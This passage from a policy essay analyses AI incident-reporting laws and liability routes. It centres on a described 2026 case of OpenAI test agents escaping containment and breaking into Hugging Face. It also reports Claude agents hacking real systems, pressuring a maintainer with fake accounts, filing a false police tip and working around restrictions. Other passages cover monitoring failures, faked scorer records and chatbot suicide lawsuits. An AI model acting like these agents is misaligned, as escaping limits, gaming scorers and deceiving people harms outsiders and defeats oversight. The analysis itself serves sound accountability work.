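OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so it is not surprising that it detects this particular attack. An alert also might not have stopped the agents, since staff had received one on 27 June and let the run continue.

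OpenAI makes a similar claim about the safeguards in its commercial products. In experiments after the incident, adding the standard instructions and surrounding software from those products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers for a hacking test, but not to leave out monitoring, which could have run throughout without changing what the agents could do.

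Even on 19 July, OpenAI was slow to stop the agents. Responders began shutting down the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the 12:03 alert. In that time, agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI's staff said in August that they had used AI to search more than seven billion logs. Forlini estimates that the investigation used computing power worth $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. OpenAI shut down the research model and now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

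OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The run continued on 27 June because nobody saw a need to stop it, whereas under the new rule uncertainty is a reason to pause. OpenAI is also specifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which might have helped on 7 July.

Hugging Face did not sue or publicly ask for damages. In late July, Delangue asked OpenAI to release the full record of what the agents had done, so that researchers could study it, and to provide "$100 million worth of computing power" for building cyber defences. The computing power was meant for the wider community of developers who use Hugging Face. It would not have compensated the company for its own losses, such as the time its staff spent rebuilding systems, although The Next Web called the request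 a bill. When TechSpot reported on the two requests, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either.

In an interview on 2 August, Delangue said that Hugging Face had reported the attack to the authorities, as it had to, and that OpenAI engineers seemed to have made mistakes (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). He wanted the companies that create agents to be accountable for cyberattacks, and called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks. He did not mention any payment to Hugging Face.

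OpenAI partly met his request for the agents' records later that month. It gave Wijk and colleagues the transcripts but let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. Outside researchers could therefore read a detailed analysis but could not check most of it.

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Whether OpenAI owed Hugging Face an explanation is a separate question from whether the law required it to report the incident or whether anyone could bring a computer-crime or negligence case over it.

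### Was the harm too limited to matter much?

Several facts support judging OpenAI less severely. The agents accessed only five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no damage to its public models and datasets. Forlini reports that many people praised OpenAI for its candour. OpenAI published a detailed chronology that included its own mistakes, and gave outside researchers access to the agents' private reasoning. It also volunteered that agents had used other people's exposed credentials to create pages on Hugging Face in May, an incident it says had no known connection to the July break-in. Few companies have disclosed so much about a failure in their own laboratories, and harsh treatment could discourage others from doing the same. Wijk and colleagues say they considered this risk when writing their report.

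This is a good argument about what should happen to OpenAI after the break-in. The small amount of harm would reasonably reduce any compensation, and a company that explains itself fully has done part of what it owes. But the small amount of harm is weak evidence that the precautions on 7 July were adequate, because the agents had obtained credentials for Hugging Face's databases and source code and could have done far more damage if they had been pursuing something other than a better test score.

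Luck may also have helped to limit the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same time, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. All the main coordinators they identified were among those that stopped. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were inside Hugging Face, so it can't have stopped them to protect that company.

The disclosure was unusually full, but Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents a week after it ended, and only because it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled. If Hugging Face had not detected the intrusion, OpenAI might still have worked out what happened from the files it found on 20 July, but Hugging Face would have depended on OpenAI to tell it.

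## Which incidents must be reported, and what follows from a report?

An incident report can warn people who are still in danger, help the authorities respond, and show other developers what went wrong. Some of them need the information sooner than others. In July 2026, Hugging Face needed to know within hours which of its credentials OpenAI's agents had taken. The authorities needed to know within days whether the agents were attacking anyone else. Other developers could have used the information for months to check whether their own test environments had a similar route to the internet.

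*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists further uses for incident reports, such as finding out whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurance policies. It counts an event as an incident if it caused real-world harm or was a near miss, meaning it could have caused harm but didn't.

If OpenAI had reported its agents' escape in May, the report would have come too late to prevent it but more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The duty to report therefore fits better with ongoing answerability than with after-harm liability. It requires telling someone what a system did rather than compensating anyone, and it can apply when nobody was hurt.

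### What the laws require

Three American states have passed reporting laws for developers of the most capable models. California's law, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follow it closely. New York's reporting rules and the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, five days before the agents got into Hugging Face.

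All three laws apply to *frontier models*, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They also define a "critical safety incident" in nearly the same words. Any of these events counts:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
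3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

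The European Union's AI Act has two rules on reporting incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems such as recruitment tools, while Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", as the European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance. Article 55 is the relevant rule for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and it obliges them to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

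The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detail on the reporting duty. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which must be reported within five days according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for deaths, and fifteen days for most other serious harm. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm.

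| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act | Determining that one has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
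| Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Becoming aware of the model's involvement, known or reasonably suspected | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

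In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had proposed California's 15-day reporting deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators got this down to 72 hours and added the wording about reasonable belief. That wording makes it harder for a company to delay a report by saying it is still investigating.

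The state penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is small, at less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report, but the penalty sections of all three laws don't cover it. The EU's maximum penalty is much higher, but the Commission could not begin enforcing these rules until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). That was about three weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face.

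### Would these laws have caught the incidents of 2026?

The break-in at Hugging Face is an obvious test of these laws. Another is a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and a report in The Business Times describe the incident. It took two months to detect and report, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

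The third event in the table is hypothetical. During a test before release, an agent escapes its sandbox and moves through the developer's network until staff stop it. Nobody outside the developer is harmed.

| Law | Break-in at Hugging Face | False tip to the police | Escape that harms no outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No, according to state officials. Nobody suffered "bodily injury" and the damage was far below $1 billion | No. Claude misled the police, and the law covers deception "against the frontier developer" | Only if the agent deceived its developer in a way that showed "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
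| New York and Illinois, had they been in force | Probably not, for the same reasons | No, for the same reason | Same as California, but with a 72-hour deadline |
| EU | Probably, as a serious "cybersecurity breach" | Probably not, because it caused no serious harm | Probably not, unless the agent copied the model's weights out |

The result for Hugging Face depends mostly on the words "death or bodily injury". OpenAI lost control of its agents, and they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, which is the kind of conduct the law was written to cover. But even a cyberattack that cost its victims $900 million would not count as the second or third kind of incident if it injured nobody. The $100 million of computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive asked for would be a tenth of the $1 billion required.

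The fourth kind of incident doesn't require any injury, and it is the one the break-in most arguably fits. Agents took over OpenAI's package service and faked some of their records, and OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of its own staff. But exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously a "deceptive technique", and the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments aimed at the automated scorer. The law gives no way to measure whether a catastrophic risk has "materially increased", so a developer that would prefer not to report could easily decide that it hasn't.

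*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have adopted his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. That bill defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and one of its examples was a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. That definition would have fitted the break-in much better because it didn't require anyone to be hurt.

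The police tip could also fall outside the state laws if Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 with fewer than 10^26 operations, because the model then wouldn't count as a frontier model. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents with less powerful models. A small model can still waste detectives' time or point them towards an innocent person, so the computing power used in training is a poor guide to this kind of harm.

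In Europe, the third event might be exempt even if it were serious, because Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the break-in if only its unreleased research model had taken part. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

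Other states may repeat the gaps in California's law, SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus among state bills, including one in Michigan. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, explains that SB 53 aims to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. The law will generate very little of that evidence because its definition of a reportable incident excludes nearly every incident so far.

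### Deadlines that start with discovery

OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were responsible for the break-in. If the break-in had met every law's definition of a reportable incident, OpenAI's report would have been due on 23 July in New York and Illinois, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California. Hugging Face had cut the agents off more than a week before the earliest of these dates.

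All the deadlines depend on what the developer knows. A company that takes two months to notice a false police tip, then reports it the next day, would meet even a 72-hour deadline. A "reasonable belief" standard helps only if someone has already seen the relevant facts. A developer that doesn't monitor its agents has less to report than one that does, and may look safer as a result.

In August, OpenAI asked California to address part of this problem through SB 53. Under its proposal, companies would have to watch new models while they train and evaluate them, and look for serious events like a model hacking into a computer or getting hold of confidential data. OpenAI also proposed stricter cybersecurity rules for the whole of development. The company had lobbied against the law a year earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

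One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could protect OpenAI's lead, because competitors may find the cost of these safeguards harder to absorb. That suspicion is reasonable, especially as OpenAI says its own new safeguards have caused great cost and delay. But the rule could still be a good one whatever OpenAI's motives, because without some duty to monitor, companies would have to report only the incidents they happen to notice. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to monitor it, and California could limit the requirement to large developers.

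### What happens to a report once an agency has it

In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports. It can pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but doesn't have to. The same is broadly true in New York and Illinois. None of the three laws requires the agency to investigate, the developer to fix the problem, or anyone to tell the victim.

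The reports are also exempt from all three states' public records laws, with good reason, since a report might describe a flaw that attackers could use. But other developers will then learn about incidents mainly from annual summaries, in which the agency combines reports and removes names. California's first summary is due after 1 January 2027, New York's a year later, and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. A developer could therefore repeat a mistake that another company reported to Illinois almost two years earlier.

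Members of the public can also file reports, as Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police could have done. Victims therefore don't have to wait for the developer to report an incident, but each agency "shall" review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. Victims also may not know that an AI was involved, or whose it was.

Even if there has been no incident, large developers must send the states a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The California and Illinois laws also protect employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. An engineer worried about a smaller danger gets less protection under either law, unless the company has also broken that law. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent section.

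### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

Hugging Face itself told the public about the break-in it suffered, but most of what the public knows about similar incidents comes from developers and government testers.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

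AISI reported a separate case from one of its own tests in July. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

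On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers smaller incidents on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The developers deserve credit for these disclosures, since SB 53 probably didn't require them. The disclosures also suggest that OpenAI's failure in July was not an isolated case, because several developers' agents reached real systems from inside a test. Each developer would have benefited from learning about the others' mistakes sooner.

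GovAI points out that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators, and infers that the reporting rules have important gaps. But state agencies keep incident reports confidential, so the public wouldn't have learned of the incidents from California even if developers had filed dozens of reports. Stronger evidence of gaps is that California officials looked at the best-known incident of the year and said it didn't have to be reported.

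### GovAI's proposals

GovAI recommends seven changes to the state and EU rules:

1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
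6. Test *safe harbours*, which protect companies that report early and candidly from some legal consequences.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

Near misses matter because they reveal danger before anyone gets hurt. By SB 53's standard, the break-in at Hugging Face was itself a near miss, since the agents held credentials they could have used to do far more damage. The main difficulty is volume. If a company's agents complete a million tasks a day and break a boundary in one task out of 10,000, it will have 100 near misses a day, or 36,500 a year. No state office could read them all carefully. A workable rule might require a separate report whenever an agent reaches a system its developer doesn't control or takes credentials it shouldn't have, and only a regular count of other near misses.

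The recommendation about internal use would change less in the states than it might seem. State laws don't exclude laboratory incidents, since their reporting forms must already include a question about whether an incident "was associated with internal use". But laboratory incidents rarely injure anyone, so adding training and evaluation to the definition would catch few extra cases if lawmakers kept the requirement for death or bodily injury. The change could make more difference in Europe, where the AI Act exempts testing before a model is on the market.

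An independent investigation could examine what Wijk and colleagues couldn't, such as how OpenAI handled the earlier warnings. An investigator with legal powers could ask who read the alert on 27 June, who approved the restart on 7 July and what that person knew. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have annual audits by independent auditors with no financial interest in the company. These audits will check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, which is useful but doesn't explain why a particular incident happened.

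The other proposals also address problems from July. Better tracing would have let Hugging Face ask OpenAI to stop its agents, though agents trained to hack might remove or fake whatever identified them. A duty to share a repair plan might have led a regulator to ask why OpenAI was restarting the tests while the package service was still connected to the internet.

Companies have to start preserving data before an incident happens. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission considers it essential for companies to track and document relevant information continuously, because early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a provider learns about it.

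### Candour and liability

A developer that reports an incident may create evidence against itself. OpenAI's admission that some early signals "should have" triggered a response would help anyone who wanted to sue it. A company's lawyers will often advise it to say as little as possible, even if its engineers want to warn everyone.

In October 2026 the White House's AI task force warned developers that they had to report and resolve security incidents or face unspecified consequences. On 12 November it urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that companies would report critical incidents. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) attributes this account to an official who said that the old approach to cyber incidents could discourage companies from sharing information.

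The two positions are compatible in principle, because a government can punish companies that fail to report incidents and be more lenient with those that do report them. But a company deciding what to report needs to know how it will be treated. In between, the Federal Trade Commission had raised the threat of legal action over product safety. The task force's advice also doesn't bind the states or prevent private lawsuits. The European Commission instead reassures companies that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts that this will hold in practice.

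#### The example of aviation

American aviation has had a safe harbour since 1976. A pilot who misreads an instruction and flies at the wrong altitude without causing harm can send a confidential report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the space agency NASA runs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the pilot's name and other identifying details, then uses the report to warn other pilots and controllers.

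NASA has no power to punish pilots, and the FAA's regulations prevent it from using these reports as evidence against them. If a pilot files within ten days and meets other conditions, the FAA will also waive the penalty for the mistake, though it can still record that a violation occurred. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, and the programme excludes crimes and accidents.

A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents without deciding who should pay. Federal law prevents anyone from using the Board's report, including its opinion about the cause, in a lawsuit for damages. Injured passengers can generally still use the investigators' factual findings behind that opinion.

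Aviation is an imperfect comparison for AI. Pilots have a strong personal reason to want safer flying because they are on board. Aviation's reporting system also protects individuals who made honest mistakes, whereas most proposals for AI would protect the company. A closer equivalent would let an engineer report a problem to a neutral body without the employer's approval.

#### What victims could lose

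IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours that would protect companies from legal liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. This protection could disadvantage victims. If Claude's attack on the software project had caused its maintainer losses, the logs held by Claude's developer might be the only proof of what happened, and a broad safe harbour could keep those logs out of court. The developer could then avoid liability to the maintainer because it had reported the incident to someone else.

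A narrower safe harbour could waive only the regulator's penalties, leaving victims free to sue. New York's and Illinois's laws already separate penalties from lawsuits. Both expressly preserve people's rights under other laws, though neither lets anyone sue over a failure to report. But this version gives companies little reason to be candid. If the most a state can waive is a penalty of $1 million to $3 million, a developer that fears a much larger lawsuit will still want to keep quiet.

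Some ways of encouraging reporting don't take anything from victims. IAPS suggests that developers could pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. A government could also limit any leniency to developers that promptly tell the people they harmed, which would help those people make claims.

Aviation's approach of protecting reports about near misses but not accidents seems the most promising for AI. When an agent escapes and harms nobody, protecting the report doesn't weaken any injured person's claim, and other developers still get the warning. When somebody is hurt, the developer should have to report the incident, but the report should not protect the developer from a lawsuit.

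Even a safe harbour for near misses could hurt a later victim. Someone suing over the July break-in would want to show that OpenAI already knew about the escapes in May and June, because it is easier to prove a company negligent if it ignored a known danger. The safe harbour should therefore protect the report, but not the logs, alerts and internal messages that would show what the developer knew.

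## Who has to pay once harm is done?

People who have lost money, their health or a relative because of an AI system need a legal claim to get compensation, which an incident report doesn't provide. There are five main routes. In the table, a product is *defective* if it is less safe than the law requires, and an *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's losses.

| Route | Who can use it | What they must prove | Earlier duties and records that help |
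|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care | The defendant failed to take reasonable care, and this caused a loss the law compensates | Risk assessments, earlier alerts, and what staff did about them |
| Product liability | People a product injures, or their relatives | A faulty design or missing warning caused the injury; carelessness is often irrelevant | Design decisions, safety tests, the warnings users saw |
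| Computer-crime law | Prosecutors, and victims in some cases | Someone intentionally got into a computer without permission | Instructions to the agent, access logs |
| Contract or indemnity | The parties to the agreement | A broken promise and a loss, or an event the indemnity covers | The contract, and records of whether each side kept to it |
| Public enforcement | Regulators and attorneys general | A breach of the law they enforce | Published safety promises, incident reports, internal documents |

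### When an agent breaks into a stranger's systems

The obvious US federal law to use against a hacker is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prosecutors can enforce and victims can sometimes sue under. Its main offences require a person to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation. This requirement is a problem for a company like Hugging Face because no human at OpenAI intended to hack it, as Zick (2026) points out in *When AI Becomes The Hacker*. The agents can't be defendants, and no court has yet decided how to assess intent when an AI system breaks in.

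Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see a way around this in a clause about recklessness. A prosecutor could call OpenAI reckless for switching off safeguards and leaving its agents an indirect route to the internet. But the clause applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result, so the access must still be intentional even if the damage is only reckless.

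The court decisions that Cohen and colleagues cite don't solve this problem. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man named Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers. In 2021 a court found that a plaintiff had adequately alleged intent against Porsche, which had sent cars a software update that did unintended damage. Morris and Porsche both chose to send code to other people's machines, whereas OpenAI was trying, however badly, to contain its agents. It would be different if OpenAI had discovered the agents inside Hugging Face and let them continue.

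Victims also cannot sue under the CFAA over the negligent design of software, which is close to what Hugging Face would want to allege. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order does not change what prosecutors have to prove.

#### Why negligence is the likelier claim

A negligence claim doesn't depend on intent, and Zick thinks it may fit the break-in better. Hugging Face would first have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care. It seems likely that OpenAI did, since a company that trains agents to hack can foresee that an escape would endanger outsiders.

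Hugging Face would then have to show that OpenAI was careless. The best evidence would be the warnings in May and June and the decision to restart the tests on 7 July. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to relax a safeguard, including the risk assessment, the containment they relied on and who approved it. Such a record can defend a company against a charge of recklessness, but it could also support the charge. If someone at OpenAI wrote on 7 July that the package service was still connected to the internet, Hugging Face's lawyers would want to use that as evidence.

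OpenAI's later repairs would be less useful as evidence, because American courts generally don't let a plaintiff prove negligence by pointing to safety improvements the defendant made after the harm. Allowing this would discourage companies from making such improvements. Hugging Face therefore couldn't cite OpenAI's later removal of the package service as proof that OpenAI had been careless.

Causation would be fairly easy to prove, since both companies' records show the agents moving from OpenAI's network into Hugging Face's. The kind of loss could be a bigger obstacle. Hugging Face mainly lost staff time and the money it spent rebuilding its systems, and American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. Hugging Face would probably argue that the agents damaged its property when they took over its servers, but a court might not agree.

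Under strict liability, Hugging Face would not have to prove carelessness. The law professor Ryan Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to adopt that rule for AI makers if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Another law professor, Anat Lior, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. Courts might also infer fault when an agent is found inside a stranger's server, though a developer could reply that the agent used a flaw nobody knew about.

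#### Repeated incidents

That reply gets weaker with each incident, as it did for OpenAI between May and July. Since then, Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed that their models reached real systems during tests, so any developer running a similar test now knows about the danger.

Hilbert (2026) argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that it is enough for a victim to show that the developer's decisions made the category of harm a foreseeable risk, even if the developer did not foresee the exact attack. A developer could therefore be liable without having predicted which software flaw its agents would use or whose computers they would enter.

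Earlier incidents also affect what counts as reasonable care. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, and OpenAI isolates models from the internet during research. A competitor that leaves a hacking test connected would have to explain why it didn't do the same. But Axios notes that norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging, so a court could accept any of several precautions.

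Victims also have to know that something happened before they can make a claim. Cohen and colleagues report that Anthropic found the first three of its break-ins by reviewing its own test records after OpenAI's disclosure, and that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything. Without that review, those two might never have known they had a claim.

#### "The AI did it"

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants in civil cases from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It applies to defendants who developed, modified or used the system that allegedly caused the harm. The barred defence corresponds to "It was Jones, not me" in Duff's example, with the AI system in the place of Jones.

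AB 316 mainly prevents a responsibility gap in which everyone blames a machine that can't pay damages. It doesn't itself make a company liable. Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI was careless, and OpenAI could still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person was partly at fault.

#### Contracts

A victim with a contract may not need to prove carelessness. Zick advises companies to settle in advance who bears the cost if a supplier's AI escapes and compromises their systems. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so the terms of their agreement might matter. But agents also took over an application that someone else was running on Modal, and its owner, like most bystanders, may have had no agreement with OpenAI.

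Contracts can also move a loss onto the weaker party. For example, JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their own AI agents cause, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

#### Proposals in Congress

The White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new safety rules, but experts doubt that current American law covers agents that go rogue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). To cover a case like Hugging Face's, either bill would have to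 omit the CFAA's requirement that someone intended the break-in.

### When a chatbot harms the person using it

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT helped him plan his death. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* makes seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, one over the design and one over a failure to warn, and two allege negligence on the same grounds. Another is under California's Unfair Competition Law. The last two are a *wrongful death* claim, which covers the family's own losses, and a *survival action*, which covers claims Adam could have brought if he had lived.

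The parents' claims overlap deliberately, so that they can still argue that OpenAI was negligent if a court decides that ChatGPT isn't a product. If the court decides that it is one, they may not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Under one California test for faulty design, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

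OpenAI mainly argues that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death. It said in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*). Both sides can use the referrals as evidence. They suggest that OpenAI had built in some protection, but also that its software had repeatedly detected signs of danger, so a jury could reasonably ask why the conversations continued.

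OpenAI also argued that Raine had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as ThePrint reports. After the family sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents. California courts generally wouldn't accept these changes as proof for the family's negligence claim, but they do allow such evidence for its strict product liability claim.

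*Raine* has moved slowly. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge put twelve lawsuits against OpenAI under joint management and paused them until the courts assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's order in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. No trial or ruling on fault appears to have followed. More families are suing, and Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three new cases in the same court in October.

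In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and treated the chatbot as a product for that purpose. The defendants had argued that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech, but the judge was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech at such an early stage. Google remained a defendant because, as Hilbert explains, it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks.

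Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026 without disclosing the terms, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot was defective or caused the death. The 2025 ruling may help other families get past the first stage, but it doesn't bind the California judges handling *Raine*.

The break-in victim and the family face almost opposite difficulties:

| | Company that an agent hacked | Family of a chatbot user who died |
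|---|---|---|
| Likeliest claim | Negligence | Product liability and negligence |
| Relationship with the developer | Often none, so it must establish a duty of care | The user was a customer |
| What went wrong | Careless containment or monitoring | A faulty design, a missing warning or a lack of care |
| Causation | Fairly clear once someone identifies the agent | Disputed, because the user may have had earlier problems |
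| Loss | Mostly financial, which courts may not compensate | A death, which the law clearly recognises |
| Most useful records | Earlier alerts and the approval to run the test | The chat history, and tests of how the model treats vulnerable users |

### Europe's new product liability rules

From 9 December 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes it easier for consumers to bring a claim like the Raines'. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of negligence. It covers products that first go on the market or into service after 8 December, a date that a correction in May 2026 settled. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. A family whose child used a chatbot that went on sale in November 2026 might therefore have to rely on the older rules, even if the harm happened in 2027.

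A directive also generally needs national laws before people can use it against a company. Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the new Directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must do the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, so breaching a duty that applies before harm can make it easier to prove liability afterwards. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these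 presumptions.

A manufacturer that can still update its software after a sale is liable for defective updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. It also can't use its terms and conditions to exclude liability to an injured person. But unless a member state has removed this defence, the manufacturer isn't liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. The defence could matter a lot for AI, since developers often find new behaviour only after release.

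Hugging Face couldn't claim under the Directive, because only human beings can. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of non-professional data. Someone whose family photographs are deleted by an agent can claim for the loss, but would have to rely on data protection law if the agent only copied them. A developer also has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service, which could rule out claims over a research model that escapes during a test.

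#### The directive that the Commission withdrew

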